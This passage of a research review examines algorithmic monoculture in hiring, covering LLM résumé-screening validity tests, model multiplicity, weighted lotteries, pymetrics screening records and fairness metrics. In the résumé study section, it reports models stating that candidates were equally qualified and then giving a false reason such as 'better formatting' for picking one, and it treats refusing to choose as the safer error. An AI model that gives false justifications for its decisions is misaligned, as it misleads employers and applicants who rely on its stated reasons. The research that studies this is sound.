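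The experiment did not test for a fixed penalty like the one on two-column CVs. If a model took the same number of points off every jumbled CV, the order of two candidates would not change. The changes in order mean that a new style affected some candidates more than others, much as random error would. Ten employers who used different models might make different errors of this kind, but ten who ran the same model on the same CV with the same instructions would largely repeat one error. An applicant could avoid that error by reformatting her CV, but she cannot know which format would help.

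### Finding the better candidate

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise the better candidate when the choice should be clear. The researchers took 186 job descriptions and used AI to write CVs that met every stated requirement. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications, or added the same number of preferred ones. One CV in each pair therefore had all the relevant qualifications of the other, plus at least one more. Nine models could choose a candidate or decline to choose.

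The researchers also made pairs of CVs with equal qualifications but different wording, and with names or awards that signalled different races and sexes. For these pairs, the right response was to decline to choose. The table gives results for six of the models. The first two columns of figures are averages over CVs written by two different AI systems, and the last covers only software engineering jobs.

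| Model | Chose the better candidate, one difference | Chose the better candidate, three differences | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% |

Most errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose. The typical model picked the weaker candidate in only about 7% of its errors, but the smallest Llama did so in 65%. Castleman and colleagues consider a refusal the safer error, since an employer can have a person look at the case. An employer that needs a complete ranking may not have that option.

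When the race or sex of two equally qualified candidates was visible, most models still chose one of them more than 10% of the time. The models sometimes wrote that the candidates were equally qualified and then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had much the same format. When the researchers required a choice, models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

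Models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average with real CVs from an internet forum than with the synthetic ones. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models generally did better, so the models that have replaced these nine probably make fewer such mistakes.

Close comparisons matter most near an employer's cutoff. Castleman and colleagues expect many applicants to cluster there when a vacancy attracts huge numbers. They also looked for errors that more than half of the models shared, and put the proportion at about one in eight. An applicant who loses to such an error may well lose again at an employer that uses a different model.

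### Alice, Juan and the people every model misses

In Creel and Hellman's example of model multiplicity, one model wrongly rejects Juan and an equally accurate one wrongly rejects Alice. If ten firms each choose between the two models at random, the probability that all ten reject Juan is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The probability is the same for Alice.

The remedy works because the two models miss different people. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds for real models. They used the same imitation of a hospital's records as Watson-Daniels and colleagues to simulate a care programme with limited places. In one setting, the hospital had 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the next year. The researchers produced hundreds of models with nearly the same accuracy by varying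 the patient information the models used, resampling the training data, shuffling its order or slightly altering a finished model.

A typical model gave about 219 of the 250 places to qualified patients, so it missed about 101 of the 320 who qualified, or 32%. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place from any model, depending on how the researchers had varied the models. If different models had missed different people, almost everyone who qualified would have got a place from at least one. With the least effective method of varying the models, nearly every patient missed by one model was missed by all the others. Varying the patient information or resampling the data worked best.

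One reason is that all the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Choosing at random among models doesn't help people if every model scores them too low.

Jain and colleagues also note that a model in such a set can't be arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, because it serves the decision-maker as well as any of the others. They still think relying on one such model everywhere may be unfair.

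### What a lottery near the cutoff costs

An employer can add randomness to its selections without building more models. *Allocation Multiplicity* tests a limited version of the weighted lottery that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the test, a hospital gives three-quarters of its places to the patients with the highest scores and fills the rest by a weighted lottery among the next-highest scorers, with two entrants for each remaining place.

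With 250 places, 86.9% of the patients selected this way qualified, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% when the hospital took each model's top scorers. The largest loss in the main comparisons was about two percentage points, and the researchers describe the typical loss as around 1%.

The lottery also did fairly little to vary who got a place. With 250 places, a patient had a 94% chance of getting the same result in two lottery selections, compared with 95% to 99% for two of the equally accurate models. With 500 places, the lottery figure fell to 89%. Drawing at random from all selections with equally many qualified patients would have lowered the figures to about 80% with 250 places and 70% with 500, but the hospital can't do this in advance because nobody yet knows who will qualify.

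Under the same scheme, each of the ten employers hiring from the 1,000 bookkeepers would read the top 300 applications on the shared list, plus 100 drawn from the 200 people ranked 301st to 500th. If the draw is unweighted, each of those 200 has a 50% chance of being read by any given employer and will almost certainly be read by at least one. The number of people whom every employer rejects unread falls from 600 to about 500. If the ranking has a validity of 0.4, the expected performance of the applicants read falls only from 0.39 to 0.37 standard deviations above the average applicant.

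But the lottery doesn't help anyone ranked below 500th, including bookkeepers who rank that low because of the two-column penalty. Each employer must also hold its own draw, or the same 600 people would still be rejected everywhere.

### When the training records are the problem

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out mathematically when a developer with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. This depends on the source of the errors. Retraining can remove errors that come from chance within the training process, such as a random starting point, but every model trained on the same data is likely to repeat errors that come from gaps in that data.

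Suppose 1% of good bookkeepers learned the work in an unusual way, and a vendor trains its software on the records of 100 good bookkeepers. The chance that none of the 100 has this background is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, ten models trained on these records may all reject such applicants, because the data contain no example of a good bookkeeper with that background. To reduce the chance of having no such example to 1%, the vendor needs about 459 records. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable risk that all the models fail a person.

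Training again on the same data does help if the result depends mostly on chance within the training process. Let q be the probability that one model is wrong about a person, and ρ the largest probability that a different training sample would change the prediction while the random choices in training stayed the same. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible training samples, the probability that k models are all wrong about that person is at most

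(2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.3^k, or about 0.24% for five models. However, an algorithm this stable needs far more data than an ordinary one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each model separate data is usually more practical. Five models with the same q, each trained on its own full-sized sample, would all be wrong with probability 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

The two-column penalty came from records in which that layout was rare, so the error is mostly in the data. Ten models trained on those records would probably all penalize the layout to some degree, and choosing among them at random would not put the bookkeepers back in consideration. Models trained on separate records from ten vendors would be more likely to do so. These results assume that each person has a correct classification, and the worst-case proof also assumes that some available rule classifies everyone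 correctly. Hiring data is messier, so the theory is a better guide to which remedies can work than to how much data a vendor needs.

### What people think of chance

Many people who might face such a lottery seem to dislike the idea. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 adults in the United States. They explained that equally good models can disagree about particular people. Each participant then considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or putting employees on probation. None concerned hiring. Participants rated the fairness of a model, learned that a second model was equally good but made different decisions, and rated the first model again.

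Their overall ratings hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the model would make good or fair decisions fell by about 0.12 points, while agreement that it was appropriate to use rose by about 0.13. Participants had much stronger views about what to do when two models disagree. Meyer and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of solutions. Participants chose a human expert's decision in 79.5% of the pairs that included it, but a random decision in only 27.9% of the pairs that included that option. They also tended to reject simply using the original model, though they usually preferred it to a random choice.

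These answers do not settle what people would think of a lottery among job applicants. The survey described one organisation making one kind of decision, while the main argument for randomising is that many employers would otherwise reject the same person. Meyer and colleagues observe that, in that single decision, an outsider can hardly tell a random choice from one made by an unexplained model. People were also less opposed to chance when the decision gave someone a benefit, as a job offer does, than when it imposed a penalty.

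The option participants liked best would also make employers' decisions more varied. If each of ten employers sent its doubtful applications to its own recruiter, applicants near the cutoff would get up to ten separate judgements. The employers would have to pay for the extra reading, and if models disagree about many applicants, they would lose much of the time the software saves.

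## What records of deployed hiring systems show

Records of how often different employers reject the same people are rare, because each employer sees only its own applicants and vendors seldom share their data. For the 2026 study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics. They found that applicants failed every screening they faced more often than they would if the decisions were independent. It is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from employers sharing a vendor, because weaker applicants would often fail anyway.

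### Four million applications to one vendor

The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed from the paper but could not veto the paper's findings.

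Each client's model was trained to distinguish the game results of the client's own employees from those of random profiles in the vendor's database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The random profiles always came from the same database, so the models shared a source of training data even when clients chose very different employees. There were 555 separate models, although HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that the researchers used one algorithm for all positions.

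The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a pass and a lower score as a rejection. About 58% of applications passed. Pymetrics recommended this coding, but it simplifies what recruiters saw, since some clients received three or five grades instead of two. Bommasani and colleagues also treat failing the screening as rejection by the employer, though they have no record of who got an interview or a job. They acknowledge earlier research on smaller pools, where applicants in the bottom half of a ranking reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

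### Racial gaps at particular positions

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions, 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants passed. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar results. Bommasani's team then tested each position separately, correcting for the false positives that come from running hundreds of tests.

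| Group | Pooled pass rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If applications to those positions from Black and Asian people had passed at the same rate as those from the most successful group, about 11,500 more from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed. Gaps between men and women were much rarer, with 17 positions having an adverse impact on women and one on men.

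Pooling can hide such gaps completely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for the public, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. For the warehouse jobs, 60 Black and 45 white applicants pass, and for the finance jobs, 40 Black and 55 white applicants pass. The Black pass rate in finance is 0.73 times the white rate, but across both kinds of job, 100 of the 200 applicants in each group pass. At pymetrics, pooling probably also diluted large gaps with small ones, since very few positions put white applicants at such a large disadvantage.

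The gaps arose even though players were not asked for their name or race and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith she guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She added that the employees pymetrics trained the models on probably weren't very diverse.

About 60% of applicants did not give their race, and the researchers could not test positions where fewer than 30 people had given it, so they expect their count of affected positions and applicants to be too low. The ratios could be too high or too low if people who gave their race did better or worse than people who didn't. Raghavan and Kim (2026) also call the four-fifths threshold "a crude test" in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

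Harver, the vendor that owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Harver had earlier described its tools as "fair and unbiased" based on an audit for New York City, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which came out ten months before the study.

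### Failing every screening

Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position, so their records can't show repeated rejection. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% (some 3,600) failed all four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them (about 21) failed all ten.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with an independence baseline. For each applicant, they took the rejection rate at every position the person had applied to and multiplied these rates together:

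baseline chance of failing all four = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

They then averaged the results over all applicants with the same number of applications. If the four positions reject 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants, the product of those rates is 3.6%. That is also how often all four would reject if each received a different, randomly chosen applicant.

The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, and a statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected the average 41.8%, about 3% of people would fail four out of four. About 0.02% would fail ten out of ten, which is fewer than one of the 522 people.

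Employers could end up rejecting the same person for several reasons. The simplest is that they used the same model. In these records, 42 models served more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers, and an applicant scored by the same model at two companies got the same score twice. This happened to very few people, so it can't explain most of the repeated rejections. Far more people had the stored results of a single game session scored by different models.

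Some of the repetition may not come from sharing between employers. The researchers counted positions, and a person can apply to several positions at one company. Since there were only 555 models for 1,746 positions, two of those positions might well use the same model. Suppose someone applies to four positions at one company, each of which rejects half its applicants, and two of the four use the same model. The chance of failing all four is then one in eight, compared with a baseline of one in 16.

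### If everyone applied everywhere

People who failed everywhere might simply have applied for the wrong jobs. The researchers could test this because the pymetrics models always gave the same score for the same game results, so the vendor could score people for jobs they had never applied for. It did this for a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models.

Every person passed at least 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. So the models were far from sharing a single ranking and cutoff, which would have made each person pass all of them or none. This was the weak form of monoculture, in the terms Creel used in Smith's interview.

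Bommasani and colleagues also ran a more realistic analysis, since nobody applies to every job. For each person, they collected every model that shared at least one applicant with a model that had assessed that person. They reasoned that people who apply for the same job probably have similar interests and constraints. Including these models raised the average number per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's collection. The share of people who failed every model drawn first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 under the baseline.

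The 25 is an average over strong and weak applicants. The person who passed 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6% chance of failing all of 25 models drawn at random, and would need to try about 60 to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%. Passing a model only means that the application goes to a recruiter.

Newer software may score CVs less consistently. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms by the campaign group Privacy International, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The algorithm also scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If an applicant applies to ten employers that use such software, the ten scores are closer to independent, so rejection by all ten is less likely. But consistently higher scores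 for AI-written CVs would still put the same people at a disadvantage each time.

### Strong and weak applicants

The baseline assumes that everyone who applies to the same positions has the same chance of passing. Because real applicants differ, this is a serious weakness when the baseline is used to measure the effect of sharing.

Suppose half of all applicants are strong and pass any given screening with probability 0.8, while the other half are weak and pass with probability 0.2. The employers share nothing, and their decisions are independent among applicants of the same strength. A strong applicant fails four screenings with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.2%, and a weak one with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 21% of all applicants fail all four. Each employer rejects half of its applicants, so a baseline that treats rejections as independent across all applicants is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Someone who compared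 the two figures might wrongly conclude that the employers were using the same software.

| | Independence baseline | Independent employers, strong and weak applicants | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail four out of four | 6% | 21% | 10% |
| Fail ten out of ten | 0.1% | 5% | 4% |
| Applications needed to bring the share who fail everywhere below 0.1% | 10 | 28 | 25 (simulated) |

The first two columns describe the made-up market. Its employers reject half of all applicants, somewhat more than pymetrics did, but different assumptions can match the pymetrics figures almost exactly. Suppose 15% of applicants fail each screening with probability 0.88, and the other 85% fail with probability one third. Independent employers would then reject 41.5% of applications, and 10% of people would fail four out of four and 4% ten out of ten. Three adjustable assumptions can easily fit three numbers,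 so the match is not evidence that pymetrics applicants were really like this. It does show that the published rates are compatible with employers who screen independently.

People who send many applications may also be weaker than average, since those who find a job usually stop applying. That would raise the rate at which they are rejected everywhere but not the baseline, which uses the rejection rates for all applicants to each position.

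Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of how good the applicants were or of how well the models identified good workers. They say this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection, but not their finding on racial gaps. Others have been less careful. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, told its members that sharing a vendor can tie employers' decisions together for reasons unrelated to applicants' qualifications. That may be true, but these records cannot settle it. The Stanford HAI summary states that the tools "increase racial bias" and shut the same people out everywhere, but Bana told Smith that "there is no causal evidence in our paper".

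Sharing almost certainly caused some of the repeated rejections. Applicants' game results depended partly on luck, and pymetrics reused them across employers. If each employer had run its own session, some people who failed because of a bad day would have passed at the next employer. The records don't show whether sharing caused a tenth of the excess rejections or most of them.

### A comparison with invented applicants

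The researchers support the baseline mainly with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Each CV generally went to only one job, so Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs as belonging to the same person if they had the same name and matched on nine other traits, such as club memberships and pronouns.

The baseline fits these data well. Among the 318 invented people with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, against a baseline of 33.3%. Among the 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard from nobody, against a baseline of 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the observed rates did not differ significantly from the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

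But Kline and colleagues had made their CVs about equally appealing to isolate the effect of names and other traits. Their invented applicants can't be divided into strong and weak ones. For example, the experiment has no applicant whom four companies would all reject for lack of experience. The baseline should therefore fit these applicants well even if employers agree closely about real people.

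The comparison does test whether the traits that stayed the same, such as names, led to repeated rejection, but it would miss discrimination about as large as the gap Kline and colleagues found between white and Black names. If half of the applicants had a 25% chance of hearing back and the other half 23%, which is close to that gap, the share who failed four times would exceed the baseline by less than 0.05 percentage points.

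Bommasani and colleagues list other differences. The experiment covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics jobs went up to director level and London was their most common city. Employers in the experiment contacted about a quarter of applicants, and pymetrics passed more than half. The baseline adjusts for the difference in rates, but no adjustment can restore the differences between applicants.

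A fairer comparison would use records of real people who applied to several employers with no vendor in common. No such records are known.

### When the right answer is known

Outside hiring, researchers can often check whether a system was wrong. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same baseline to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognised spoken commands, identified emotions in faces, or classified reviews as positive or negative. The study covered three rival systems for each task and used eleven datasets with known answers.

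On a set of recorded spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, shared failures were more common than independent errors would produce, although the systems came from different companies.

Improvements did little for the examples that every system got wrong. When one company's system improved, examples that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones. If hiring software develops in the same way, people whom every vendor misjudges may gain little as each product improves.

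These shared failures are errors, but sharing did not necessarily cause them. Some recordings are noisy, and any system will struggle with them. Toups and colleagues tried a baseline with easy and hard examples and found that it fitted better, but only if about a quarter of the examples were so hard that error rates on them were roughly three and a half times the overall rate, values they consider quite extreme. They preferred the simpler baseline because what counts as hard depends on who is judging, and a photograph that confuses software may be easy for a person. They also note that someone whom every system fails suffers the same consequences whatever the cause.

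That last point is right about the harm but wrong about the remedy. Separate rankings could help a bookkeeper whom all ten employers reject because of a page layout, but if they reject her because she makes mistakes in the accounts, employers using separate, accurate rankings would reject her too.

A medical test in the same paper shows how much agreement can arise without shared software. Two dermatologists and two AI models judged 656 photographs of skin lesions, and their answers were checked against biopsies. Both pairs failed together more often than the baseline rate, and the dermatologists exceeded it by more than the models did. On the photographs that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together at the baseline rate, so their extra shared failures came from cases that people also found difficult.

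The rate at which both models failed was 8.2 points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. Difficulty for people doesn't explain this gap, since the dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones. The models apparently shared a weakness that the dermatologists didn't have, and the researchers could detect it because they had the biopsies and the dermatologists' judgments for comparison.

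### Adjusting for difficulty can hide a shared mistake

The baseline for expected agreement can be adjusted for an estimate of how hard each case is. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried this with language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, including the smaller of the two datasets in which Kim and colleagues had found correlated errors. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than expected. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

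Jo and colleagues then showed that the same adjustment can go wrong in the other direction. They trained 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict people's incomes from census data. These models were bound to resemble one another, but they appeared independent when analysed alone, because the analysis counted anyone they all misjudged as a hard case. The resemblance showed only when the researchers added other types of model that made different mistakes. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

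In hiring, applicants take the place of the questions. Suppose an economist estimated each bookkeeper's ability from the decisions of the ten employers who bought the same list. All ten would have rejected the 200 people with two-column CVs, so those people would appear to be weak bookkeepers. Adjusting for this estimated ability would leave no excess to explain, so the results would not show the penalty.

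The simple baseline counts differences between applicants as an effect of sharing. A baseline that learns those differences from the employers' decisions can include shared mistakes in its estimates of them. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable baselines and looking for the reason when the results differ. In hiring, no baseline can make up for missing information about how good the applicants are.

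### What data would separate the two

The most direct test for shared errors would be to hire some of the people who failed. In Smith's interview, Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. A vendor and several clients could do this with people who had failed multiple models, without telling managers which hires these were. If these people did as well at work as those who had passed, the models shared an error, but if they did much worse, the models agreed because they were right.

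Suppose 70% of ordinary hires do well in their first year and only 50% of those who had failed the screening would. A trial with about 90 hires in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. A smaller difference would require many more hires. Only 21 people failed all ten of their applications, which is far too few, so a trial would have to start with people who had failed three or four. Performance would also be hard to measure fairly. If supervisors had the same bias as the software, their ratings would seem to confirm that the software was right.

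An easier test is to let people play the games again. If many of those who failed everywhere passed on a second attempt, their repeated failures had come from reusing the results of one unlucky session. Practice could also raise second scores, so people who had passed would have to replay the games for comparison. Consistent results would rule out bad luck but not a consistent error, because the games might score someone too low every time.

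Neither test shows what would happen if employers stopped sharing a vendor. To find out, researchers would need to follow applicants while some employers switched to a new vendor and others stayed, preferably with the switch dates chosen at random. If sharing matters, applicants' results at the employers that switched should become less correlated with their results at those that stayed. Researchers would also need records of job offers, because a change in who passes the screening may leave just as many people without work, as Hedden and Raghavan argue in reply to Creel.

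## Which fairness measures and legal tests register the harm

Even with complete records of who applied, who passed and how they later performed, an auditor must still choose what to calculate. Most formal definitions of fairness compare groups at a single employer. Creel and Hellman argue that software can meet any of the standard definitions and still misjudge the same people wherever they apply. A small hypothetical market shows how far their claim holds.

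### Five employers and four ways to choose

Suppose 1,000 people, in two groups of 500, apply to all five employers in a market. In each group, 200 people would be good at the job. Every employer passes 200 people from each group. As in the bookkeepers' case, 200 applicants have two-column CVs, and 80 of those would be good at the job. Each group contains half of the 200 and half of the 80.

The employers might choose in any of four ways:

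- They share a list with the layout penalty. It rejects everyone with a two-column CV and gives the 80 lost places to people who would not be good at the job.
- They share a perfect list, which passes exactly the 400 good applicants.
- They judge separately. Each makes as many mistakes as the penalised list, but about different people.
- They each draw lots, so their decisions are statistically independent.

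| | Shared list with penalty | Perfect shared list | Separate judgements | Lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each group that each employer passes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of good applicants that each employer misses, in each group | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| People whom all five reject | 600 | 600 | 293 | 78 |
| Good applicants whom all five reject | 80 | 0 | fewer than 1 | 31 |

The 78 is the independence baseline, calculated from 0.6 to the fifth power. When employers judge applicants separately, 293 people are rejected by all of them, because employers who can recognise a good applicant reject many of the same weak ones. The bottom row comes closest to measuring the harm in dispute, but nobody can fill it in without knowing who would have been good at the job.

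### Rates, mistakes and scores

Selection-rate parity requires an employer to pass the same share of each group, and the impact ratio measures how far the employer falls short. The ratio is 1.0 in all four columns, so it cannot detect the use of an arbitrary trait that is equally common in both groups. It also flags some criteria that hardly anyone would call unfair. If 80% of the women and 60% of the men who apply for nursing jobs hold a nursing licence, a hospital that passes every licensed applicant and no one else has a ratio of 0.75.

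Equal error rates are a stricter requirement. An employer must miss the same share of good applicants in each group and wrongly pass the same share of the others. The penalised list misses 40 of the 200 good applicants in each group (20%) and passes 40 of the other 300 (13.3%), so it meets the requirement exactly. An auditor who compared CV layouts instead would easily see the penalty, because the list misses every good applicant with a two-column CV and none with a one-column CV. But she would make that comparison only if she already suspected the layout.

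A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score are equally likely to do well, whichever group they belong to. Here the only scores are pass and fail. In each group, 80% of those who pass the penalised list and 13.3% of those who fail would be good at the job, so the list is calibrated between the groups. It is badly calibrated between layouts, since 40% of the rejected two-column applicants would be good at the job and none of the rejected single-column applicants would.

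The example satisfies both requirements only because the two groups contain equally many good applicants. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why they otherwise conflict. Let p be the share of a group who would be good at the job, v the share of those passed who are good, and m the share of good applicants whom the employer misses. Then the share of the others whom the employer wrongly passes must be

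(p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v) × (1 − m)

With p = 0.4, v = 0.8 and m = 0.2, this is 13.3%, as in the example. If only 30% of one group would be good at the job and v and m stay the same, it is 8.6%. An employer that makes any mistakes will then fail one requirement or the other, so a failure does not by itself show that anyone did wrong. Both measures also depend on reliable records of performance. If supervisors underrate one group, a fair score can look miscalibrated, and a score biased against that group can look accurate.

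Creel and Hellman are right about all three measures. The penalised list satisfies them at every employer, and 80 good applicants still get nowhere.

### Comparing one person with another

Some measures do without groups. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and four other computer scientists proposed individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar treatment. Let P(x) be applicant x's probability of passing, and let d(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how different two applicants are for the purpose of the job. The requirement is that, for every pair,

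|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two equally good bookkeepers have a distance of 0, so they must have the same probability of passing. The penalised list is certain to pass one and reject the other because of a page layout, which is the largest possible violation of this requirement. Establishing the violation doesn't require showing that the layout is more common in some group.

However, the measure gives the same result for shared and separate mistakes when applied to one employer at a time, because an employer that judges for itself also rejects 80 good applicants and passes 320 others just like them. The difference appears only if P(x) is the probability of passing with at least one employer in the market. Under separate judgements, that probability is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, for every good applicant, whereas under the penalised list it is 100% for 320 of them and zero for the other 80.

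The result depends on how someone chooses to define d. If the vendor bases d on how similar two files look, a two-column layout makes otherwise similar applicants count as different, and the penalty passes the test. This is Westen's point that people are alike only relative to some purpose. Almost any cutoff would fail the test, since the applicants in 400th and 401st place may be nearly identical, yet only one advances. To satisfy the formula, an employer would have to lower the probability of advancing gradually down the list, which amounts to a lottery near the cutoff.

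Equality of chances, the standard behind Jain, Creel and Wilson's weighted lottery, gives similar results. It requires that people with equally strong claims to a job have equal chances of getting one. Its proportional form also gives people with weaker claims a smaller chance. The penalised list violates the standard because 80 good applicants have no chance, while 320 with the same claim are sure to pass. But the perfect list also violates the proportional form if any of the 600 weaker applicants has a slight claim, and many employers would reasonably reject that conclusion. The standard also allows every employer to use the result of a single lottery permanently.

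### More groups

An auditor could try to catch the layout penalty by checking many more groups. Michael Kearns and three co-authors developed this idea, called subgroup fairness, in 2018. They were worried about software that treats large groups equally only because unequal treatment of the smaller groups within them averages out. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are Black women, Black men, white women and white men, 250 of each, and the software passes 200 Black women, 200 white men and nobody else. It has then passed 40% of Black applicants, white applicants, women and men alike, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately will find two impact ratios of 1.0.

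Kearns and his co-authors proposed checking every subgroup in a large collection that the auditor defines in advance by simple rules. A subgroup's violation score is its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its pass rate and the overall pass rate. People with two-column CVs are 20% of applicants, and none of them pass, compared with 40% of applicants overall, so their score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. That is a large violation, equal to 80 missing passes per 1,000 applicants. If ten of every 1,000 applicants used a rarer layout and the software rejected them all, their score would be only 0.004, and an auditor who tolerates scores up to 0.01 would not flag it. Kearns and his co-authors built their subgroups from protected traits such as race and sex, so their own audit would not include page layout.

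They limited the collection because every imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misjudges. Creel and Hellman's objection to repeated misjudgement suggests a test that an imperfect classifier can pass. The test is how often the other four employers misjudge the 80 good applicants whom the first one misjudged. Because the first employer's mistakes define the group, the test is informative only about the other four. If the employers judge separately, the second one misses about 16 of the 80, which is the same 20% that it misses among all good applicants, but if they share the penalised list, it misses all 80. The test doesn't require guessing which trait the 80 have in common, though, like equal error rates, it does require knowing that they were good.

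### Counting people who fail everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2022 that almost all formal fairness measures describe a single model, and that almost all need groups. The ratio they used in their experiments covers the whole market instead:

share of people who fail everywhere ÷ product of the employers' failure rates

This is 7.7 for the penalised list (600 divided by 77.8) and 1 for lots. It is always 1 with a single employer, so it measures only repetition.

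The perfect list also scores 7.7, because the ratio counts all rejections, mistaken or not. Separate judgements score 3.8, although those employers share only some ability to recognise a good applicant. So the ratio rises when enough employers penalise an arbitrary, evenly spread trait, but it rises just as much when their agreement is justified. The pymetrics records posed the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues could avoid it in some experiments, where they knew the right answers and counted only wrong predictions as failures.

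The size of the ratio can also mislead. When five employers share a list and each rejects 60% of applicants, the ratio is 7.7. If each rejects 90%, all five reject 900 people, compared with 590 if they decided independently, so the ratio is only 1.5. If each rejects 20%, the ratio is 625. When ten employers share a list and each rejects 60%, the ratio is 99, although the number of people rejected everywhere is still 600, as it was with five employers. Ratios from different markets are therefore a poor guide to which market treats people worse. The number of extra people whom everyone rejects is easier to interpret. With five employers, it is 522 at a 60% rejection rate, 310 at 90% and about 200 at 20%.

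Bommasani and colleagues also defined a version for groups. It multiplies each group's rejection rates across the employers, averages the results over the groups, and divides by the same baseline. For the penalised list, that gives exactly 1, because each group's rejection rate equals the overall rate. Even if the layout is much more common among women, so that 65% of women and 55% of men fail at every employer, the group version rises only to 1.07. Averaging over large groups hides most of the repetition, which helps explain why their experiments with census records found little excess failure for racial groups and more for individuals.

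### When there are only 200 jobs

Hedden and Raghavan's reply to Creel rests on the difference between passing a screening and getting a job. Suppose each of the five employers has 40 jobs. The employers hire one after another, each choosing at random from the applicants it passed who are still available.

| | Screening: penalised list | Screening: separate judgements | Jobs: penalised list | Jobs: separate judgements |
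|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People who get nothing | 600 | 293 | 800 | 800 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 7.7 | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Successful among the 80 good two-column applicants | 0 | 80 | 0 | about 31 |
| Successful among the 320 good single-column applicants | 320 | 320 | 160 | about 124 |

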